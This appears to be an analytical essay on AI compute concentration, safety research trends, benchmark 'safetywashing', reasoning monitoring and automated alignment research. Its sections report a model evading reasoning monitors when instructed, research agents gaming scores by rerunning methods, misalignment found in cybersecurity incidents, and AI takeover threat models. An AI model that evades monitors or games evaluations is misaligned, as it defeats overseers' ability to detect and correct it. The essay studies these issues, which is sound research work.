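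Even these companies, taken together, were on track for their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so building that capacity from scratch would cost very roughly $70 billion.

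OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, which lets them grow without paying large sums in advance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
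| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how much of each parent company's compute goes to its AI laboratory. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed how much electrical power it uses. By the median estimates, the developer with the most compute had 2.8 times as much as the one ranked fifth. If both trained their models in the same way and used the same share of their compute for training, the 2020 scaling law implies that the fifth developer's loss would be only about 5 percent higher.

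All five are rich, but Epoch AI notes that the leading developers don't use a lot of the world's AI compute, so a new competitor with enough money could still enter. There may be less room for newcomers within a few years if OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their compute faster than the total supply grows. After that, the two companies couldn't keep growing at their present rate unless the world built chips and data centres faster.

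The suppliers also have a stake in who wins. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Whoever controls the chips can influence who trains a leading model, so control is more concentrated than the number of developers suggests. But the scaling laws don't require five companies to own most of the chips. Deep learning would work just as well if a government bought the same hardware and rented it to anyone.

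It is also unclear whether the money led to the progress or the progress attracted the money. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, and investors had by then given it $141.1 billion, according to the filing figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Those investors were buying into a company whose models already sold well. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of compute. Capital therefore seems to follow success at least as much as it produces it, but the effect on concentration is similar, because whoever is ahead can raise the money to stay ahead.

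### Companies and universities

Universities fell behind companies in AI research well before the present spending boom. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. By then the average company model was 29 times as large as the average university model. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with about 20 percent two decades earlier.

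Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual statistical report, uses Epoch's list of notable models. Companies produced 51 of the notable models of 2023, universities produced 15, and collaborations between the two produced 21. The industry share rose from about 60 percent that year to nearly 90 percent in 2024 and, according to the 2026 edition, to over 90 percent in 2025.

A model can get onto Epoch's list through a record benchmark result, heavy citation, historical importance or wide use. Wide use favours companies with products to sell, so part of the imbalance comes from the definition. The figures on model size don't have this problem, and they show the same imbalance. They also fit the view that compute is the reason, because universities fell behind most clearly in the work that needs the most compute, while they still produce much of the most cited research.

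Salaries could also explain some of the shift. Even with a billion dollars' worth of chips, a university would still have to persuade people to turn down companies' offers. In 2021, non-defence US government agencies gave academic AI research about $1.5 billion, according to Ahmed and colleagues, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Legislators can change that funding even if the way AI works stays the same.

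### How close the leaders are

Few developers spend this much, yet even the richest have not stayed ahead for long. Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Some of these changes mean little, because two models a fraction of a point apart may be equally good, and a different set of tests could reverse their order. Epoch changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, partly to estimate the uncertainty better and to compare models directly. But measurement error can't explain the basic finding, because a developer with a large lead would have kept it however noisy the tests were.

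The developers' ranking on the index also doesn't match their ranking by spending very well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index in November 2026. Google DeepMind had probably been using more compute than Anthropic eleven months earlier, and Meta had access to one of the largest stocks of chips in the world. Anthropic's compute had grown a lot in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

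In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for others to run and modify, had been about four months behind the best closed models since the start of the year. The gap is larger for some skills. Epoch AI found that in October the best open-weight model on tests of hacking ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Companies usually keep a finished model private for some time, so the gap between developers' private models could be larger or smaller than the gap the public can measure.

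These gaps are short compared with the time that careful testing might take. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, which assumes an invented figure of 20 weeks for the leader to achieve complete safety, lengthening its lead from four weeks to seven lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 65 percent. However, seven weeks is the time between one leader's release and the next one's, and a rival might have needed much longer to build its model. Still, the measured gaps make it hard to argue that the leading AI developer can finish its tests without being overtaken.

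### Getting the same result with less compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which in principle should help developers who have ideas but little money. Estimates of this reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual factors of 5.3 to 1.8. They also concluded that extra compute contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms.

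Aaron Scher (2025) got the high figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* by looking at how quickly the training compute needed to match a model's benchmark scores fell after that model appeared.

The two figures measure different things, because loss on ordinary text misses much of what post-training adds, while benchmark scores include it. A later developer can also distil a stronger existing model or train on its output, and the compute used to train that model doesn't appear in the later developer's total. Catching up therefore takes less compute than getting somewhere first. Scher's figure applies more to followers, and it doesn't show that the leading companies become 60 times more efficient every year.

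In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested well-known algorithmic improvements one by one in small models. Combined with estimates from other research, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, whereas earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Developers training small models have therefore benefited much less than the largest companies, which can afford to train at scale. This suggests that the effects of new ideas and of money are hard to separate.

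A simple calculation shows what efficiency does to a lead. Suppose that the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and that the compute needed to match any earlier result falls by a factor of a. A follower with 1/r of the leader's compute is then behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln (ga)}$$

With g = 4, roughly OpenAI's recent growth in computing power, the lag in months is as follows.

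| Leader's advantage in compute | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.5 times | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The first row uses the ratio between OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The second uses roughly the ratio between Anthropic and Z.ai in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, and Z.ai spent $183 million on compute for research. Open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which fits the higher values of a. However, Z.ai has probably increased its spending since then, and prices differ between the United States and China.

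Better methods make capital less important, as critics of the pessimists would hope, but they also bring more competitors close to the leader, which makes things worse in most of the race models. Wider access would therefore answer pessimists who complain that only the rich can take part, but it could also make the race worse.

### DeepSeek's published cost

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer building capable models for less money. It released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. V3's technical report gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which newspapers compared with the tens or hundreds of millions that American companies were spending.

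DeepSeek got its figure of $5.576 million for V3 by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training of V3, including a small amount of post-training. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes staff, data and the price of the 2,048 chips used. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, which doesn't include the cost of developing V3.

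The achievement was considerable even after these corrections. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula for compute gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored better than that model on most benchmarks.

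Dario Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and cost about what one would expect after that much progress in efficiency. He had a stake in the question, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was calling for limits on selling chips to China. But his account fits the calculation above, in which a follower can match an older model with a small fraction of the original compute.

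DeepSeek still thinks compute matters and, despite its reputation for thrift, was moving towards using more of it, like its richer rivals. In its report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, the company wrote that the model knew less about the world than the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute, and that it planned to use more. DeepSeek also spent over a tenth as much on post-training V3.2 as on pre-training, a far higher proportion than for V3.

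### Whether heavy spending makes developers careless

The data support the pessimists' description of the industry as a few developers who spend heavily and stay close together. But none of the series measures how careful developers are, so they can't show that the spending has made anyone less careful.

The compute deals named in Anthropic's IPO filing total about $782 billion to $807 billion over 2026 to 2036, according to Tom's Hardware. An earlier draft prospectus gave $518 billion. The Korea Times reported this as spending for the coming year, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* says it covered a decade, which fits the contracts much better. Anthropic owes several suppliers a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips, although it can cancel some deals, including a very large one with SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware estimates that the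 five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026, so the company can't afford a long stall in sales.

At the end of June 2026, though, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay those five suppliers for more than a year even if it made no sales.

Nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest customers had no long-term contract. They could leave quickly if a rival released something better, which gives the company a reason to hurry. But they could also come back, so winning them first doesn't provide the lasting advantage that a race requires.

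Anthropic also says in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. This is the company's own account, in a document meant to attract investors. If it is accurate, a company can spend heavily and still show some restraint, but we don't know how much longer Anthropic would have waited if its costs had been lower.

To find out whether financial obligations make companies less careful, researchers would have to track a measure of care, such as the weeks of testing before each release, at the same companies as their obligations grew. They could also compare companies with similar compute costs under different laws. Even a clear correlation could mislead them about which came first, because a company that tests less may release its models sooner, earn more and spend the extra money on compute.

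## Studies of what researchers work on: theory, capability and safety

The pessimists claim that understanding goes unrewarded and that safety research lags behind. If they are right, this should be visible in the papers published at the main AI conferences. Several teams have counted those papers, but none counted exactly what the pessimists have in mind.

### How much theory researchers publish

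*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) used a language model to sort papers from five leading AI conferences into theoretical and empirical work. Theoretical papers made up 10 percent of the total in 2014, 15 percent in 2015 and 6 percent in 2024. The method seems to work reasonably well. It labelled 10.3 percent of the papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2019 as theoretical, and researchers themselves described 9 percent of that year's submissions as mainly theoretical.

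Theory's share of papers fell because empirical work grew, while theorists kept publishing. A drop from 10 to 6 percent means fewer theory papers only if the total number of papers grew by less than two thirds. At three of the largest conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), the number of accepted papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2024 alone.

Two other studies point the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper about reproducibility, reports that topics calling for experiments took up a growing share of papers at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. The share of papers with public code fell at all five in 2025, so outsiders can now check fewer of those experiments. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that six classic machine-learning topics declined at NeurIPS and ICML before they declined in the rest of the field, although these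 older topics aren't necessarily theoretical.

We have no good measure of the kind of theory that Soares says is missing. Sorting papers into theoretical and empirical doesn't identify it, because a proof that a training procedure settles on an answer counts as theoretical even if it reveals nothing about what the trained model computes. An experiment that traces how a model adds two numbers is much closer to a science of artificial minds, but it counts as empirical. The pessimists' claim is also about what developers reward, so salaries, promotions and access to chips would be better evidence than counts of accepted papers, which measure what researchers produce.

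### How much of the research is about safety

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an online analysis, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model sorted them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 in the safety class.

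| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew more than sevenfold from a very low start, while the total number of papers nearly doubled. The share of safety papers depends heavily on the definition, though. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12 percent, from January 2020 to March 2025.

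The largest group of safety papers, 657 of the 2,328, is about interpretability. These make up only 1.2 percent of the papers the three conferences accepted, but they show that researchers can build a career on understanding trained models. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, accounts for 27 papers in eight years. The true output is larger, because a lot of safety research appears only in preprints, workshops and blog posts.

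The timing fits the claim that safety research follows events. Safety's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until 2022 the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, or making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Papers on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring went from almost none to appearing regularly once models could plausibly deceive someone. Some delay was unavoidable, because nobody could have run experiments on deceptive language models in 2019. The delay matters if companies release dangerous systems before anyone understands them, and counts of papers can't show whether they do.

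Companies write few of these papers. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, so the three companies together contributed to at most about a tenth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had ties to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search for these ties missed some, and companies don't publish all their safety work. But companies build nearly all notable models, so most people who present safety research at conferences are probably studying systems that someone else designed, as the pessimists say.

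### "Safetywashing" and the benchmarks

A paper can count as safety research without making AI any safer. Researchers usually show progress with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and a score may rise only because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

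They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of zero and a variance of one. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, captured 71 percent of the variation between models. Finally they ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

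$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $m$ is the number of models, assuming no ties. If four models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and safety ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, the correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, or 80 percent. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison using estimated training compute instead of the capabilities score. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

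| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82 | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 | 83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79 | 80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33 | 34 |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28 | −9 |
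| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −50 | −32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67 | −67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88 | −91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked capability. They treated any correlation under 40 percent as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

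Even the choice of formula can make a calibration score track a model's accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (one if it was right, zero if not), where lower is better. If two models are perfectly calibrated, but one is always 60 percent confident and the other always 90 percent, their scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The more knowledgeable model looks better calibrated, even though both are perfectly calibrated. In the language models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, whereas a measure of calibration error alone had 20 percent.

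These results help with a question that Jensen and colleagues' model left open: how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. In 2024, knowledge of ethics improved with scale, resistance to jailbreaks didn't, and sycophancy got worse. A single number for how safety responds to capability would hide these differences. The correlations compare finished models, so they don't prove that any particular safety paper was useless. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

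### What later studies found

Later work supports the warning but casts doubt on treating safety as one property separate from capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

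In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from a version of BBQ as safety progress. BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

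The format of a test also affected model rankings more than its subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge gave similar rankings even when they tested different things. Refusal tests, however, gave the expected result, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 data, using only the benchmarks that didn't track capability. Except for the three jailbreak tests, most of these benchmarks also had little relation to one another. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

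Some of the patterns people find may be accidents of small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Across seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. On one benchmark, a program that labels everything "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

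As Soares feared, some of the tests that companies could show officials measure the wrong thing. But researchers discovered this by measurement, without a theory of how the models work. A regulator could require companies to report each test's correlation with capability.

### A safety method that depends on how models are built

Safety teams soon began monitoring the steps that reasoning models write out before answering. A second model can read the steps as they appear and alert someone if they mention, for example, a plan to get round a restriction. This doesn't require interpreting the model's billions of weights. Developers had discovered that models solve harder problems when they reason in writing, so the safety method was a by-product of capability research.

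Researchers knew that monitoring a model's written reasoning might not keep working. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI was still expanding the use of monitoring in August 2026, but in September its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitoring was less dependable than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information, and it could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to.

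OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company still concluded that the field needs ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

A change of design may make the problem worse. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* that part of Astra repeats some of its processing internally, without writing anything down between repetitions. Studies suggest that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. If so, a company that insisted on fully written reasoning would need two to ten times as much computing for the same answer, and would have a strong reason to drop that requirement.

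Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay readable. He expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and OpenAI's overview doesn't link the decline to the design. Some critics worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the idea and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

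The episode is good evidence that safety methods can depend on features that developers chose for other reasons and may later drop. It is weaker evidence against deep learning itself, since the old and new designs both use it. A binding standard could preserve readable reasoning if it made every company pay the extra cost, as the common rule in Gan's model slows all the companies together.

### The case for learning from real systems

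Moderates accept that safety research follows events and think this is mostly how it should work. Engineers made boilers, bridges and aircraft safe largely by testing them, investigating failures and changing the designs, often before anyone had a complete theory of why metal cracks. A theory developed without a working system has nothing to correct it, so its mistakes can persist for as long as people support it. The commenter who brought up the Wright brothers argued, against Soares, that researchers without working systems tended to judge a theory by its proposer's status.

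Ren and colleagues provide some data to support this argument. They list plausible arguments for and against each area of safety research, then show that such arguments predict the measurements poorly. One such argument is that a more intelligent AI won't fall for simple tricks, so resistance to attack will come with scale. This was roughly true of older tests with reworded or misspelled questions but false of jailbreaks, although the same argument applies to both. Another argument is that smarter AIs will be more moral. More capable models did know more about ethics, but they were also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine-learning safety research, though they accept that speculation can help identify possible dangers.

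Measuring how safety properties change with scale can also help researchers plan ahead. They can leave the properties that improve to the companies and work on those that stay the same or get worse. Researchers who saw the 2024 correlations could have predicted that sycophancy and knowledge useful for weapons would need more attention in larger models. This makes safety research less reactive than the pessimists suggest, at least for problems that already show up in small models.

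A team that misses a problem can add a test for it. In its alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its released models over time, and suspects that changes in training are the reason. Moderates can cite this as evidence that developers correct their mistakes, though pessimists can object that the correction came after the incidents.

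### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

If safety researchers have to react, automating their work might help them react faster. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked how alignment can keep up when AI models are helping to develop their successors. The most substantial answer so far came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, obeying jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring). Chen and colleagues did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and used its models.

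For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

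$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of this gap closed on each benchmark. A low share on any one benchmark lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 80, 80 and 5 percent of the gap gets 32 percent, where an ordinary average would give 55.

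Chen and colleagues took precautions against false progress. The agents never saw the test questions, couldn't copy answers from a stronger model and weren't told that a further benchmark existed. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The study compared each model with its own earlier version, so the gains can't come from switching to a more capable model, which is how safetywashing usually happens.

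The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large and in nearly all the simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method did better on all seven, and overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports the share closed as 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for the humans. The contest wasn't fair, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

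The check on capability was also fairly loose and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

In an early experiment on a much stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on that data scored 65 percent on a test covering all ten problems, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

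Soares predicted that AI systems would help with capability research long before they could help with alignment. The study shows that they can now help with alignment problems that someone has already turned into a test, but it doesn't compare this with how much the same models speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because they expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment take much longer. Agents also couldn't work on a failure that nobody has identified, because it would have no benchmark.

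### The failure that can't be studied first

Pessimists consider that last limitation decisive. The failure that matters most to them is an AI taking power once it is able to, and they argue that no laboratory can give an AI a real opportunity to do so without risking an actual takeover. Engineers can survive a bridge collapse and investigate it, but on this view researchers might not survive a takeover. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares concedes to the moderates that alignment research will be much easier once a truly general AI exists to study, but adds that destroying the world will also be much easier by then.

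Moderates answer that smaller failures would probably precede a catastrophe of this kind. If a system would seize a country's infrastructure given the chance, earlier related systems are likely to break into a server or lie to a tester, and researchers can learn from those failures. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small, early failures have the same causes as a fatal one.

To gather evidence on this, a safety team could publish predictions of how a new model will misbehave before it is trained, and outsiders could count the surprises. Serious failures that earlier tests gave no sign of, like the one Anthropic described, would support the pessimists, and a falling rate of such surprises would support the moderates. Researchers could also check whether fixes developed on weak models still work on much stronger ones, after long further training, and when the model has opportunities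 that its training never included. The improvements in Chen and colleagues' study held on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging, but the gap between today's systems and one that could take over is presumably far wider. The study also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A third approach is to deliberately train a model with a hidden flaw and see whether a team that doesn't know about the flaw can find it. Researchers call such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Only five of the 2,328 conference papers on safety were mainly about them, although more of this work probably appears outside conferences.

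How much such results should change anyone's mind depends on what each side predicted beforehand. Suppose moderates give a fix a 90 percent chance of still working at each step up to a stronger model, and pessimists give it 50 percent. Five successes in a row would then be about 19 times as likely if the moderates were right ($0.9^5 = 0.59$, against $0.5^5 = 0.03$). But a pessimist who expects fixes to keep working until an AI is strong enough to take power would also have predicted the five successes, and has no reason to be reassured by them. To make the question testable, that pessimist would have to name a failure they expect earlier, while people can still correct it.

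## What the companies' own records show

Several AI companies wrote down early on what they would do if money or competition conflicted with caution, and a lawsuit has made public some private messages in which OpenAI's founders discussed what AI would cost them. Nobody has a direct measure of how careful AI developers are, so comparing these records with later decisions is the closest available check on whether the need for compute changed their behaviour.

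### What OpenAI's founders thought they needed

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

OpenAI's nonprofit raised much less than $1 billion. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post that OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued it, Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless.

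At first OpenAI's founders didn't think compute was the main obstacle. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the company's research director, told Elon Musk in an email that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than top people. OpenAI (2024) released the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

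Sixteen months later Sutskever wrote that 95 percent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He had changed his mind because researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips in one training run. Before that, a large cluster let a laboratory run more experiments but couldn't make any single experiment much bigger, so a university could still compete with Google. He estimated that the change had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI was learning this firsthand as it trained a system to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment took more than a thousand processor cores, even in a simplified version of the game.

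In a July 2017 memo on "the business of building AGI", he wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. The chips would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, OpenAI's hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chips.

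The next day Brockman reported on a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was the right legal structure for OpenAI early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

This is about as direct a view as anyone can get of the pessimists' mechanism at work. A few people learned something about how neural networks improve, and within weeks they were reconsidering whether a charity could build AGI. The memo is weaker support for the claim that resources replace insight. Sutskever listed several key ideas that were still missing and said OpenAI was short of smart people to try ideas out. He compared fast computers to a particle accelerator, which physicists need but which can't replace their thinking. He also wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so his certainty about hardware didn't guarantee that he was right. His hardware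 forecast held up better, although OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 would already have cost several times his $10 billion figure to build.

### Why donations seemed too small

Sutskever's memo compared OpenAI's 600 chips with about 100,000 at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified date.

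So the founders were thinking about rivals from the start, and their need for compute is hard to separate from their wish to keep up. The price of computation was falling fast, so a laboratory willing to finish years after Google could have waited and bought the same computing for much less.

In private notes from November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed no more than $150 million for 2018 and added that more money wouldn't currently make the team move faster. OpenAI published longer excerpts from these notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to answer Musk's use of them in court. Even $150 million was more than the nonprofit raised from donors in its whole history, so the shortage was real, but the need for billions was a forecast. Musk told Brockman that donors who saw $10 billion would "run to the hills".

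Investors were easier to persuade than donors. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that the people he had approached had some interest in donating and a great deal in investing. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers later wanted a financial return and wouldn't give billions as charity.

The founders considered several ways to raise the money, including merging with a chip company, joining Tesla, and selling a cryptocurrency to the public. In his notes, Brockman ranked a for-profit company with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third. The cost of compute made a small charity look hopeless, but the choice among the alternatives depended more on who would end up in control. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused, telling him they feared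 an "AGI dictatorship", whether under him or under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind.

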